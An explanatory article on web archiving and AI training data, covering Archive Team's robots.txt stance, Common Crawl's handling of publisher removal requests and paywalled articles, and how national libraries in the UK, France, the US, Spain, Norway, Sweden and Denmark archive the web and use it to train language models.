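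WS-DL estimated that the Wayback Machine already held at least 1.3 million goo.gl links. Archive Team ran a Warrior project to get the rest, and Archive Team's *goo.gl* lists the result as "Saved!" The Wayback Machine treats capital and small letters in an address as the same, but goo.gl codes are case-sensitive, so a reader who looks up one short link may find the destinations of two and have to guess which is right.

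### The argument about robots.txt

Few site owners ban archivists one by one, as Verizon did. Those who refuse usually use robots.txt, which Archive Team ignores. The group's wiki has had a page on the subject since 2011, headed "Robots.txt is a suicide note". A website operator posting as default password (2015) quoted the page to other operators in *ROBOTS.TXT is a stupid* after finding ArchiveBot in the server's logs. Archive Team calls the file "a stupid, silly idea in the modern era" and advises anyone with secrets, "If you don't want people to have your data, don't put it online."

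Along with the insults, Archive Team argues that if an owner keeps archives out and then suffers a serious failure or goes out of business, no copy will exist anywhere. ArchiveBot reads robots.txt only to find more links to follow, which annoyed site operators further.

The message *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, sent to an IETF mailing list, makes a calmer version of this argument. It points out that technical staff often add a rule to fix a temporary problem and never remove it. A deputy librarian of Congress had tried repeatedly, without success, to lift such a rule from a part of the Library's website that held public-domain material. If a senior official cannot change the file, the file is weak evidence of what the institution wants. The message argues against giving robots.txt legal force, but does not go as far as telling crawlers to ignore it.

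The best reply is practical, because robots.txt can keep crawlers out of traps. When the wiki page resurfaced on Hacker News in August 2025, in a discussion that frontpage copied, one operator described a search page whose filters combine into billions of addresses. The site's robots.txt disallowed crawling them, but one crawler ignored the rule and spent weeks fetching these near-identical pages, which wasted resources on both sides. ArchiveBot's volunteers can spot a trap like this and tell the bot to skip it, but they have to work out for themselves what the owner has already written in robots.txt, and they don't always do so in time. During the rescue of Cohost, a social network, requests for one type of page were slowing the whole site dramatically, and the volunteers discovered this only in the last days, according to Archive Team's *Obstacles*.

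Other commenters thought an owner's wish should be enough, even without a stated reason, and one wrote that Archive Team was behaving "just as badly as the various AI companies".

Ed Summers, who writes the blog inkdroid, had made a more careful objection in 2017, when the Internet Archive was planning to rely less on robots.txt. Summers called the file an imperfect but necessary part of a conversation between publishers and archives. Site owners can use it to ask a crawler to slow down, for instance. Summers also thought that treating the web as one public space ignores a continuum between public and private. For example, a support group's open forum is on the web, but its members may not expect anyone to keep their posts for good, and the advice "Don't put it online" doesn't account for them.

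In a later post, Summers accepted that there can be ethical grounds for ignoring an exclusion, and suggested that archivists document how they handle robots.txt. Archive Team does well on that point, since it publicizes its policy and shows ArchiveBot's work in public. But it gives site owners a chance to discuss a crawl only after it has begun, when they can complain in the chat channel.

Archive Team's case for copying a site is much stronger when the site has a closing date, because nobody will be able to ask the owner later and the extra load on its servers will end when it closes. Neither reason applies to a site that is staying online, such as Telegram.

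Website owners now have stronger tools than robots.txt. Many have installed software that makes each visitor pass a test, to keep out AI crawlers, and some use programs that feed crawlers endless junk pages to spoil AI training data. These tools also catch ArchiveBot, according to the *Obstacles* page, so volunteers have to watch its jobs for signs of a block.

### The law and the volunteer

Archive Team has no formal permission from the sites it copies, and no statute gives it a right to copy them. Legal deposit covers only designated libraries. The US copyright exception for libraries and archives applies to institutions whose collections are open to the public or to outside researchers, so it does not cover a person running a Warrior at home. The rule that spares nonprofit libraries from statutory damages also protects their employees and agents, but a volunteer with no connection to the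 Internet Archive would struggle to qualify as either. The remaining defense is fair use, which anyone can claim, but no court seems to have considered it for this kind of rescue.

The copyright claims belong mostly to the users, who generally own what they wrote. Few have registered their posts, and each has little to gain by suing. The platform is more likely to claim breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account accepts its terms. This made archiving Yahoo Groups riskier than archiving Google+, where the volunteers took only public pages. Going back in after a ban could also expose them to claims under laws on unauthorised computer access.

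Volunteers may also know very little about what they are copying, since the Warrior can choose a project by itself and the computer's owner need never look at the pages. Their lack of knowledge would not be a defence in US law, because someone can infringe copyright without meaning to.

Archive Team nevertheless appears never to have been sued over its copies. One reason is surely that a company about to delete something has trouble showing that a copy harmed it. The volunteers also make no money from the work, and the copies end up with the Internet Archive, an established library that answers complaints and can hide pages. Archive Team admits in its FAQ that this arrangement makes the Internet Archive responsible for access and exclusion requests.

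Scott made a similar distinction in 2026, when Myrient, a large collection of video game files, was closing. indie-games.eu's *Jason Scott on Myrient* contrasts the Internet Archive, which has legal protections as a library, with Myrient, which operated in a legal grey area. Scott wanted the rare files to go to established preservation groups. Giving files to a library mainly provides a better place than a chat channel for people to take complaints, but it does not make the original copying lawful.

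### Who can download the files now

Anyone could once download Archive Team's WARC files. *Restoring*, an older Archive Team wiki page for people who have lost a website, explains that they could probably "just download the whole thing" from the group's collection if the group had made the copy. The Internet Archive did not allow this for its own large crawls, so for years Archive Team's rescues were among the easier parts of the Wayback Machine to obtain in bulk.

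That has changed, partly because of AI. According to the FAQ, the Internet Archive has had to restrict direct access to Archive Team's WARC files "due to scraping for LLM training and to make exclusion easier". (An LLM is a large language model.) Hiding a page in the Wayback Machine achieves little if anyone can download the files that contain it. Archive Team supports the restriction because many people who are fairly sympathetic to web archiving dislike mass collection for AI, and the group fears that open files would "tie us to" the companies that do it.

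According to the FAQ, which gives no date for the change, "many" projects are affected, so some files may still be open. The wiki shows a padlock beside the Google+ and goo.gl collections. Readers can still open the saved pages one at a time in the Wayback Machine, and Archive Team tells anyone who wants the files to ask the Internet Archive. The restriction doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

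Restricting these collections also affects people the rescues were meant to help. Archive Team describes the WARC files as the most accurate way for people to recover their own lost pages. Someone whose old site is in a restricted collection now has to save it from the Wayback Machine page by page, or write to the Internet Archive and ask.

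## Common Crawl, a web archive used to train AI models

Common Crawl lets anyone, including AI companies, download its WARC files for free without stating a purpose, whereas the Internet Archive restricts access to most of its own. Common Crawl publishes about 100,000 new WARC files a month.

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. According to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, he wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of data that only a large search company could collect. The organisation had three employees when Baack interviewed its director and its main engineer in 2023.

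### How the crawl works

Common Crawl has copied web pages since 2008 and now publishes a new crawl roughly every month. Its crawler, CCBot, cannot visit everything, so software chooses pages from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. The software ranks each domain by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone could reach it by following links from other domains. Another domain adds 1 to the score if it links directly, a half if it is two links away, and a third if it is three links away. Common Crawl chose this measure because it resists spam better than the alternatives. Domains with high scores get more of their pages into the crawl, and addresses that CCBot has not fetched for a while get extra points.

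Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web, and its crawler, CCBot, never copies a whole site. Even Wikipedia, which is in every crawl, is never copied in full. The sample also leans towards English, partly because the crawler runs on machines in the United States, so sites with several languages may send it the English version.

In June 2026 CCBot fetched 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts in just over two weeks, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 479 million of the addresses had not appeared in earlier crawls. The November crawl was slightly larger, at 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl still advertises three to five billion new pages a month on its home page, which is closer to the size of its 2023 crawls than its recent ones.

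The June WARC files, which hold the pages' HTML, came to 82.68 tebibytes after compression (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Common Crawl also extracts the plain text into separate WET files. For the two billion pages in this crawl, these took up only 5.69 tebibytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Amazon's cloud service hosts the files, and in 2026 Common Crawl also began putting some crawls on Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and datasets.

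Common Crawl's files are poorly suited to reading old pages because CCBot mostly saves only the HTML, without images or style sheets. Common Crawl's engineer has written that the captures are "not really useful" for browsing.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, including any delay the file sets between requests. Common Crawl promises only to check the file for changes "periodically", so a new rule may not take effect at once. CCBot also slows down when a server returns errors. Common Crawl publishes the network addresses CCBot uses, so a site owner can check whether a visitor using that name is genuine.

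### From crawl to training data

Common Crawl tries to avoid spam but otherwise removes little, because a researcher who wants to measure hate speech needs the pages that contain it. AI developers filter the crawls before training to remove hate speech, pornography and repeated text such as navigation menus. Most use a version that someone else has already filtered. Google made one called C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and the research group EleutherAI made Pile-CC. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an article on a marketing news site, names the newer FineWeb and DCLM and mentions more than 50 others. Developers downloaded C4 nearly 200,000 times in July and August 2024, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI data-set supplier Common Crawl agrees to stop illegal copying*. Deleting an article from Common Crawl would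 not remove it from those copies.

Common Crawl supplied most of the training text for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT descended. Baack puts its share at more than 80% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes, while Search Engine Journal gives 60% of the training mix. The two figures, both from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, differ because OpenAI used smaller sources such as Wikipedia more heavily relative to their size. Filtered Common Crawl text made up over 80% of what OpenAI had collected but 60% of the text used in training.

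Baack checked the research papers for 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of the models (64%) had used one or more filtered versions of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, because some developers, including those of GPT-4 and Llama 2, disclosed nothing about their training data. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones.

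Those figures are now three years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for current models. Such a count would be difficult to make because it depends on developers describing their data. Common Crawl treats AI training as a main use of its archive. It hosts a training dataset for the chipmaker Nvidia, its staff have co-written papers on preparing training data, and in 2026 it published a guide for website owners on how to "stay visible in the crawl that trains them".

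### Requests for removal

In July 2023 *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove the Times articles it had already collected. That November a Times spokesman said the paper was "pleased that Common Crawl complied." A month later the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and in its complaint it counted at least 16 million records from its websites in Common Crawl's archive.

The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rightsholders in Denmark, made a similar request in July 2024. In December Common Crawl's lawyer told the group that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed." Other publishers who kept asking heard that removal was 50% complete, then 70%, then 80%.

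Reisner (2025), a journalist at *The Atlantic*, then checked the files and reported in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* that large quantities of articles from the Times, the Danish publishers and others were still there. According to PPC Land's account of the investigation, the storage system logs the time of each change to a file, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016, seven years before the Times first wrote to Common Crawl.

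Reisner also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website gave false answers. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained Times articles. The tool gave the same wrong result for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them belonging to publishers, in several crawls. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes Reisner as writing that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers".

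Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied this the same day. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) wrote that Common Crawl responds promptly to removal requests and that nobody there had ever called the work "instantaneous or complete". The second point is true of the messages that publishers have made public, which described partial removal, such as 50%. But if no file had changed, nothing had been removed from the files, and Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from. They may have measured how many addresses Common Crawl had hidden from its search tool, but the lawyer's email referred to removing content "from the data archive".

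### Why deletion is hard, and why hiding does not work

Skrenta says WARC files are "immutable", so Common Crawl cannot edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. Editing them would be difficult. In the June 2026 crawl, each WARC file held about 21,000 pages, and Common Crawl's index records where each page begins in its file. Removing one article would shift every page after it, so the index would point to the wrong places. Common Crawl would have to write a new file and correct the index, and researchers who had used the old file could no longer reproduce their results exactly. Removing a newspaper with 16 million records from more than a decade of crawls could mean rewriting a large part of an archive of many petabytes.

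That makes deletion laborious but not impossible, since the WARC format allows someone to write a new file that leaves a page out. In its terms of use, Common Crawl reserves the right to remove any crawled content at any time. It chose to treat the files as permanent. A small organisation may have good reasons for that choice, but Common Crawl could have told publishers this in 2023.

Common Crawl instead leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hides the old ones in its search tools. Skrenta calls this standard practice in large-scale web archiving. Hiding a page works for the Internet Archive because the public cannot download most of its files, but people come to Common Crawl for the files. A developer who downloads a whole crawl gets the hidden articles too, and may never use the search tool.

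Skrenta also wrote that the search tools are for efficient searching, "not for legal confirmation" of what Common Crawl has removed. The warning is reasonable, but it does not explain why a search for a publisher's domain returns a false answer when the tool could have reported that the results were withheld.

### What a crawler receives from a paywalled site

Many news sites run their paywall in the reader's browser. The server sends the full article to everyone, and a script hides the text if the reader doesn't subscribe. CCBot saves what the server sent without running the script, so the complete article goes into the WARC file. Reisner found millions of articles in the archive from publications that normally charge readers, including *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

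Skrenta says that CCBot does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. This accurately describes what the crawler does and is compatible with what Reisner found. CCBot requests a subscriber-only article exactly as it requests any other page. Common Crawl's description of its material as "freely available content" is harder to defend, since the publisher plainly did not mean to give the article away.

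A publisher can keep Common Crawl from collecting the full text of paywalled articles by checking subscriptions on the server and sending non-subscribers only the opening paragraphs. It can also block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in robots.txt, as many have. By November 2025, more of the top 1,000 websites blocked CCBot than any other crawler, including OpenAI's, according to PPC Land. Neither measure removes articles that CCBot has already collected.

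### The opt-out registry

In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data did not know about these requests and that it wanted to alert them. The list includes the BBC, *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters, and by June 2026 one entry covered more than 900 news websites. A copy of the announcement from April 2026 is marked as obsolete, but that September Common Crawl's home page still linked to the announcement, under the name "Opt-Out Ledger".

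An AI developer could use the registry to drop those publishers from a training set in an afternoon. But Common Crawl does not require this, and its announcement says only that these owners asked "to be excluded from our crawls." Being on the list does not remove a publisher's old articles from the files.

Baack had proposed requiring anyone who used the data to credit Common Crawl. This would help publishers more, because they could then trace which models had trained on it. Skrenta told Reisner that policing such use was not the foundation's job and compared Common Crawl to "a bunch of dusty bookshelves".

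### The two letters of 2026

On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for US news and magazine publishers, wrote to Skrenta. Its letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), added 20 publishers to the registry, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, as Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported. Some members said they had been waiting more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to act on their removal requests. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' articles promptly on request, warn users of the registry against unauthorised use, and list publishers' contact details so that developers could buy licences.

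The Alliance also objected to Common Crawl's terms of use, which require anyone who downloads the data to cover the foundation's losses from legal claims, including copyright claims over AI training. The Alliance called this a tacit admission that such use is unlawful. That reads too much into the clause, because organisations routinely protect themselves against claims they expect to defeat. The clause does show that Common Crawl foresaw AI training and chose to permit it at the user's risk.

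Most of the Alliance's letter concerns the use of publishers' articles without permission, but it also asks Common Crawl to prohibit "the use of its repository for AI purposes" altogether. This much broader demand would cover pages whose owners have no objection, and it would rule out much of the academic language research that has relied on the archive.

Digital Content Next, which represents many large US publishers, followed in June with a cease-and-desist letter from its lawyer. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, for the British trade publication Press Gazette, that the group accused Common Crawl of having "flagrantly infringed" its members' copyright by building the datasets and by sharing them with AI companies that Common Crawl knew would copy them. The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting members' protected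 content and remove what it already held. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

According to the letter, Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was following a publisher's instructions, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The letter's most original point was that the lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, a claim that would not depend on whether the copying was fair use. A publisher would generally have to prove that it had relied on a false statement and lost something as a result. A publisher that stopped pressing for removal after seeing "no captures" might have a case, but the loss would be harder to prove because AI companies might already have trained on its articles.

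### Who pays for Common Crawl

For about 15 years nearly all of Common Crawl's money came from the Elbaz family's foundation. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $100,000. The News/Media Alliance calculated from Common Crawl's tax filing for 2024 that donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of that year's donations. More than half of the AI-related money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation, which the Alliance links to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

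Skrenta has described the AI companies' gifts as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". That seems inconsistent with the Alliance's calculation unless most of the budget came from sources other than that year's donations, such as reserves. Press Gazette still described the Elbaz foundation as the main funder in June 2026.

Skrenta also wrote that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes, and there is no evidence that one does. OpenAI used the archive for GPT-3 three years before it donated, and could have kept using it for free. The gifts may matter more in future, because Common Crawl would probably lose several of its largest donors if it banned AI training, as the Alliance wants.

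### Opting out and fair use

Digital Content Next's lawyers objected that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". This is right as a general statement about US law, and the court in the Meltwater case took the same view. Skrenta told Reisner that publishers who didn't want their work on the internet shouldn't have put it there. His argument is close to Archive Team's advice to website owners and has no more legal force than that advice.

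But the phrase does not address Common Crawl's defence that its copying is fair use. Fair use requires no permission, so honouring an opt-out request would be a courtesy. The defence therefore depends on whether the copying is fair, which courts have yet to decide for an archive like this one.

Common Crawl designed its crawls with fair use in mind. It samples sites, mostly leaves out images, and gives the results away. The sampling probably helps its case less than it appears to, because courts generally compare the amount copied with the whole copyrighted work. For a newspaper, that work can be the individual article, which CCBot usually copies in full. The variety of uses is a better argument, since researchers have cited Common Crawl's data in more than 10,000 papers, many of them unrelated to AI. However, the foundation also gives complete articles to third parties, including companies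 that could have paid for a licence. Whether giving away such a dataset is fair use is a separate question from whether training on it is.

In its response to a UK government consultation, Common Crawl argued that opt-outs from AI training should bind whoever trains on the data, not the archive that collected it. There is a good reason for this, since keeping a page out of the archive because of an objection to AI training would also deny it to linguists and historians. But the argument would be more convincing if Common Crawl required its users to respect the opt-out registry. It currently leaves that responsibility to developers who have promised publishers nothing and whom publishers often cannot identify.

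No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl. In early November 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) listed a lawsuit against another intermediary, Brave Software, which makes the Brave browser. *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave of being a "dealer" in scraped news that it sells to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Common Crawl sells nothing, which would help its defence, and it has far less money than OpenAI, which the Times sued in 2023. A publisher that sued Common Crawl would mostly want a court order to delete the files.

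## National libraries that archive the web by law

In many countries, legal deposit laws allow the national library to copy websites even if the publishers object. These laws originally covered only print, but since the early 2000s many countries have extended them to websites, which the libraries usually collect with their own crawlers.

Publishers have mostly accepted libraries copying their web pages on condition that the copies are treated like deposited books, which one person at a time can read, at the library. Copies open to everybody at once could compete with the publishers' own sites. These terms also affect what anyone can do with the archives to train AI.

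### The United Kingdom's reading rooms

The UK Parliament passed the Legal Deposit Libraries Act in 2003, but the rules that applied it to websites took another ten years. The BBC's *UK web archive goes live but not online* attributes the delay to "legal wrangling" between the British Library and publishers. The *Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* came into force in April 2013, letting six libraries copy and keep UK websites without asking the owners: the British Library, the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the university libraries of Oxford and Cambridge, and Trinity College Dublin.

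The UK Government's regulations do not cover works that consist only of sound or film, or works containing personal data that only a restricted group can see. They would therefore not cover a closed discussion group like those that Archive Team's volunteers joined on Yahoo.

Anyone can search the catalogue from home, but to read an archived page, people must use a terminal in one of the six libraries. According to *User access*, a guide to the UK rules, each library may show the same item on only one screen at a time, so at most six people can read a given page at once. The wait for a page can also be long, and the National Library of Wales' *Non-print legal deposit FAQ* says that collecting and collating the whole UK domain usually takes at least nine months. A library can put a copy on the open web only if the owner agrees.

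Libraries got the right to copy in exchange for these limits. The regulations open with a minister's finding that they do not "unreasonably prejudice the interests" of publishers. *Government Publishes Legal Deposit Regulations Review*, by the newspapers' trade body, the News Media Association, describes the association's part in the talks as protecting publishers' commercial interests while helping the government archive their work. The government's review of the regulations appeared in 2019 and called for a consultation on wider access to the UK Web Archive, according to the publishers' association ALPSP (2019). The reading-room rule still applied in 2026.

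Because readers could use electronic deposits only on the libraries' own machines, they also depended on those machines. After a cyber-attack in October 2023, nobody could read electronic deposits at the British Library until 9 April 2026, when it restored journals and e-books catalogued before the attack (British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026)). The web archive took longer to restore. *The UK Web Archive*, a British Library post that appears to date from 2026, says staff hoped to restore it towards the middle of the year.

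This arrangement lets outsiders do almost no bulk analysis. The libraries may use deposited material for their own non-commercial research, but a reader at a terminal cannot take away thousands of pages to process. UK copyright law has a separate exception for data mining in non-commercial research, but Westenberger and Farmaki (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence for cultural heritage research* that the exception is not fit for research on heritage collections.

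### France, where a password is no obstacle

France extended legal deposit to the internet in 2006. The Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF) collects most of the French web, and the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA) collects sites connected with radio and television. The French heritage code goes further than UK law by providing that passwords and other access restrictions cannot prevent collection, so robots.txt has no legal force against these two institutions. To collect a paywalled newspaper, the library still needs a working login, which in practice it has to arrange with the publisher, but the publisher cannot use the paywall as grounds for refusal.

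France limits reading about as tightly as the UK does. Only researchers whom the institution has accredited may consult the archive, on dedicated terminals.

BnF and INA published a legal guide to bulk analysis in April 2026. Its key passage appears in *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*, a 2026 report from Sweden's national library, Kungliga biblioteket, to its government. The guide's argument starts from the European Union's data-mining exception for research, which applies only to material that the researcher can lawfully access. Legal deposit gives the library lawful access, and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that an institution may combine two copyright exceptions. An institution that does so must meet the conditions of both. French law does not let anyone consult deposited works outside the institution's premises, so the mining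 and the storage of any copies it requires must also take place there.

A French researcher can therefore train a model on the archived web, but only at the archive. The researcher cannot send the text to an outside computing centre, where most institutions keep the machines that can train a large model.

### The Library of Congress asks first

US deposit law covers published works but gives the Library of Congress no general power to crawl websites. Since 2000 the library has instead chosen sites by subject or event, such as an election, and emailed their owners to give notice of the crawl or ask permission for it, depending on the kind of site. It may ask separately for permission to show the copies outside its buildings. Because it has contacted the owners directly, the library generally ignores robots.txt.

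The Library of Congress makes its captures available after a year. Where it asked a site's owner to allow wider access and the owner has not agreed, people can read the captures only on its premises in Washington. Anyone can read the rest on the open web, which neither the UK nor France allows under its deposit rules. For bulk use, the library has published small sets of files, such as samples of 1,000 documents from government sites, but it does not offer its WARC files as a whole.

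A library that asks site owners for permission can answer complaints better than the Internet Archive can, but its collection is smaller. Where the library needs permission, it must leave out a site if the owner refuses or doesn't reply. The owners of neglected sites, which are the most likely to disappear, are probably the least likely to reply.

### Spain trains models on its web archive

The best-documented use of a national web archive for AI comes from Spain. The National Library of Spain copies all sites under the .es domain once a year. It also crawls 15 themed collections, important events and sites at risk of disappearing. *MarIA*, by Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), describes a family of Spanish language models trained only on the library's crawls from 2009 to 2019. The group worked at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center as part of a government plan for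 language technology.

The library extracted the text from its WARC files on its own premises, producing 59 terabytes of paragraphs, headings, link text and some metadata. The researchers then discarded documents that were very short or full of program code, removed sentences not in Spanish, and repaired garbled characters. This cleaning took 96 hours on 100 computers with 48 processor cores each and left 2 terabytes. Next they removed documents that shared too many five-word sequences with others, which cut the collection to 570 gigabytes, or about 135 billion words in more than 200 million documents.

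Less than 1% of the extracted data remained. Some of what was removed was formatting and junk, but the last step alone removed more than two thirds of the clean text. An archive that visits the same sites every year collects the same paragraphs each time. Historians need those repeated captures to see when a page changed, but a model learns little from rereading the same page. A web archive's size is therefore a poor guide to how much training text it holds.

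The four models were small, with between 117 million and 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). Two, built for tasks such as classifying text and finding answers in it, generally beat earlier Spanish models. The researchers found no suitable Spanish tests for the other two, which generate text.

Anyone, including companies, can download the models, but in 2021 the training text was still unreleased because the library had not settled the legal position. Treating the two differently makes sense, since the text consists of other people's articles and the models mostly do not. But the project seems to have sent the extracted text to Barcelona for cleaning, which the French guide would not allow.

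### Norway measures what copyrighted text is worth

In late 2023 Norwegian rightsholders' organisations told the government that they wanted payment if developers trained language models on their members' work. The government commissioned an experiment, called Mímir, to inform a possible compensation scheme, according to the National Library of Norway's *Mimirprosjektet teknisk rapport* (2024). The library ran the experiment with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

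*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "base" collection of 40 billion words. Much of it came from the web, through Wikipedia and two ready-made collections, HPLT and CulturaX. Both include text from Common Crawl, and HPLT also includes text from the Internet Archive's crawls. The base collection also contained program code, government reports, and out-of-copyright books and newspapers.

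The "extended" collection held all of that plus 26 billion words of books and newspapers that publishers still controlled. Most of these came from paper, as the library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, which it received through legal deposit. Broadcasters and newspaper groups supplied text by agreement where scans were poor or where paywalled articles had not been deposited. Mímir therefore mainly tested the value of digitised print and did not measure what a national web archive would add.

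The team trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each:

- Four core models came first. The team trained one on each collection from scratch, and one on each starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model whose training text was mostly English.
- Nine more took the from-scratch base model and continued its training on one slice of the protected material, such as newspapers or fiction.
- The last four were versions of the core models with further training on nearly 5,000 written instructions.

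All the models were then evaluated on 28 tests of Norwegian, covering skills such as translation, summarising and general knowledge. Among models trained from scratch, the one trained on the extended collection scored on average 6.73% better than the base model. Adding only newspapers gave a 6.37% improvement, and adding only non-fiction books gave 3.22%. Fiction lowered the average by 1.40%, although it helped the model write more varied text.

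Two things make these percentages uncertain. The extended collection contained more foreign-language text, which the team had added to keep the proportions between languages the same. The nine slice models were also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, so some of their gains may come from longer training. This makes the result for fiction look worse, since the extra steps did not help. But the tests did not cover creative writing or understanding a plot, which models might learn from novels. Partly for that reason, a scheme that paid authors according to these scores would pay novelists nothing.

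The gain from protected text nearly disappeared in the models that started from Mistral 7B. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two reasons: those models had already been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar material. Starting from an existing model is much cheaper, and Sweden's national library works that way. For such a library, protected text may improve a model considerably less than the headline figure suggests.

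The team had planned to release the base models, which it believed it had permission to do. After seeing the experiment's results, but before anyone had agreed on a price, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering part of the newspaper text. The team removed about a billion words, trained replacement models that performed about as well, and released those.

### What Norway agreed to pay

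The government then told the library to seek agreements with rightsholders so that it could publish its models lawfully (National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026)). The library negotiated separately over newspapers and books. On 19 December 2025 it signed a contract for newspapers with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of 23 organisations of authors and publishers.

Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million Norwegian kroner a year (roughly €4 million), an amount that rises with inflation. The state increased the library's grant to cover the payment. The contract covers only text and excludes magazines and the specialist press. According to Kopinor's *National Library*, the articles must be more than a year old, which protects the period when news sells best.

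Publishers can withdraw their work at any time, but only from future training. If so many withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library can renegotiate or end the contract. The earliest date for ordinary termination is 1 January 2028, and models the library has already shared stay available after that.

The contract also covers publishers outside Kopinor's member organisations. Norwegian law has extended collective licensing, under which an approved organisation's agreement can include non-members' work. If that turns out not to cover AI training, Kopinor and the library will split the cost of claims from non-members equally. The same kind of licence already lets anyone with a Norwegian network address read online, but not download, about 400,000 books published up to 2005. Norway has paid rightsholders for this wider access. In the UK, which pays them nothing,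 readers of deposited e-books still have to travel to a library.

For AI, the contract treats training text and trained models differently, much as Spain did. The library may not pass the text to anyone else, although it will help deliver it to a company that has the rightsholders' permission. It may give away the models, including to businesses, under the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026). The National Library of Norway explains that users must not deliberately recreate the training material, or offer a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers unless they have a separate agreement. The library has to look for breaches and can cancel a user's licence, but it cannot take back a model that the user has downloaded, so its last resort, like any publisher's, is to sue.

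The status of a deal on books is less clear. In the foreword to Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), its director reports agreement on the terms, but according to the main text the talks continue into 2026. When Kungliga biblioteket reported to the Swedish government later that year, no book contract existed. The library also noted that the newspaper deal ran through the publishers' association, which left open how much of the money would reach journalists.

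### Sweden pays nothing, and Denmark separates research from business

Kungliga biblioteket, Sweden's national library, has built about 80 text, speech and image models. It has no contract like Norway's and relies instead on the Swedish version of the EU's research exception, which does not require payment. Several Swedish rightsholders' organisations sent the library rights reservations. The library regards these as having no effect, because the law allows reservations against data mining in general but not against mining for research.

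The library commissioned opinions on this reading from a professor of copyright law and a law firm, and both supported it. They added that research commissioned by other public bodies could also qualify, provided that the public eventually benefits from the results. No Swedish court appears to have ruled on the question. Norway could not simply follow Sweden because it had not yet put the EU directive containing the exception into national law. Its government sent a bill to parliament in March 2026.

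Sweden's library also wrote that the French guide reached the same conclusions as the library's own experts. Both agree that the research exception can cover deposited works, but the French guide adds the condition about premises. The library's Swedish version of that passage translates "premises" as "organisation", which is looser. The difference could matter because the library has used shared European supercomputers for its work. If it sent deposited text to those machines, it did something a French library could not do under the French guide.

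The library publishes the finished models with open weights, so anyone can download and adapt them, and says they are already used well beyond universities. A company that could not rely on the research exception can therefore make commercial use of a model that the library trained under that exception. The library's lawyers consider this lawful if the model neither contains protected works nor can generate copies of them. That condition is hard to meet, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and testing for every passage is impossible. Norway's licence at least forbids users to extract such passages on purpose.

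In September 2025, a Danish expert group on copyright and AI, which included a representative of the Royal Danish Library, reported that it wanted researchers to keep their copyright exception. It also recommended more openness about training data, ways to give or refuse consent, and collective licences for commercial developers. The library publishes data sets that are free of copyright restrictions and has contributed historical and public data to Danish Foundation Models, a project that universities run with companies. Supplying only such material avoids the dispute that Norway settled by paying, but it leaves out most of what Danish newspapers have published in living memory.

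## News publishers that block the Internet Archive

Hundreds of news sites now try to block web archives, and most publishers that give a reason mention AI. France's national library may collect a newspaper's website whether or not the publisher agrees, but no American library has that power, so US publishers can shut archives out.

### From Reddit to the local papers

The discussion site Reddit announced its block in August 2025. It said it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine, according to a Verge report quoted in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025). From then on, the Archive could capture only Reddit's home page, which lists the day's popular posts, and not the discussions underneath them.

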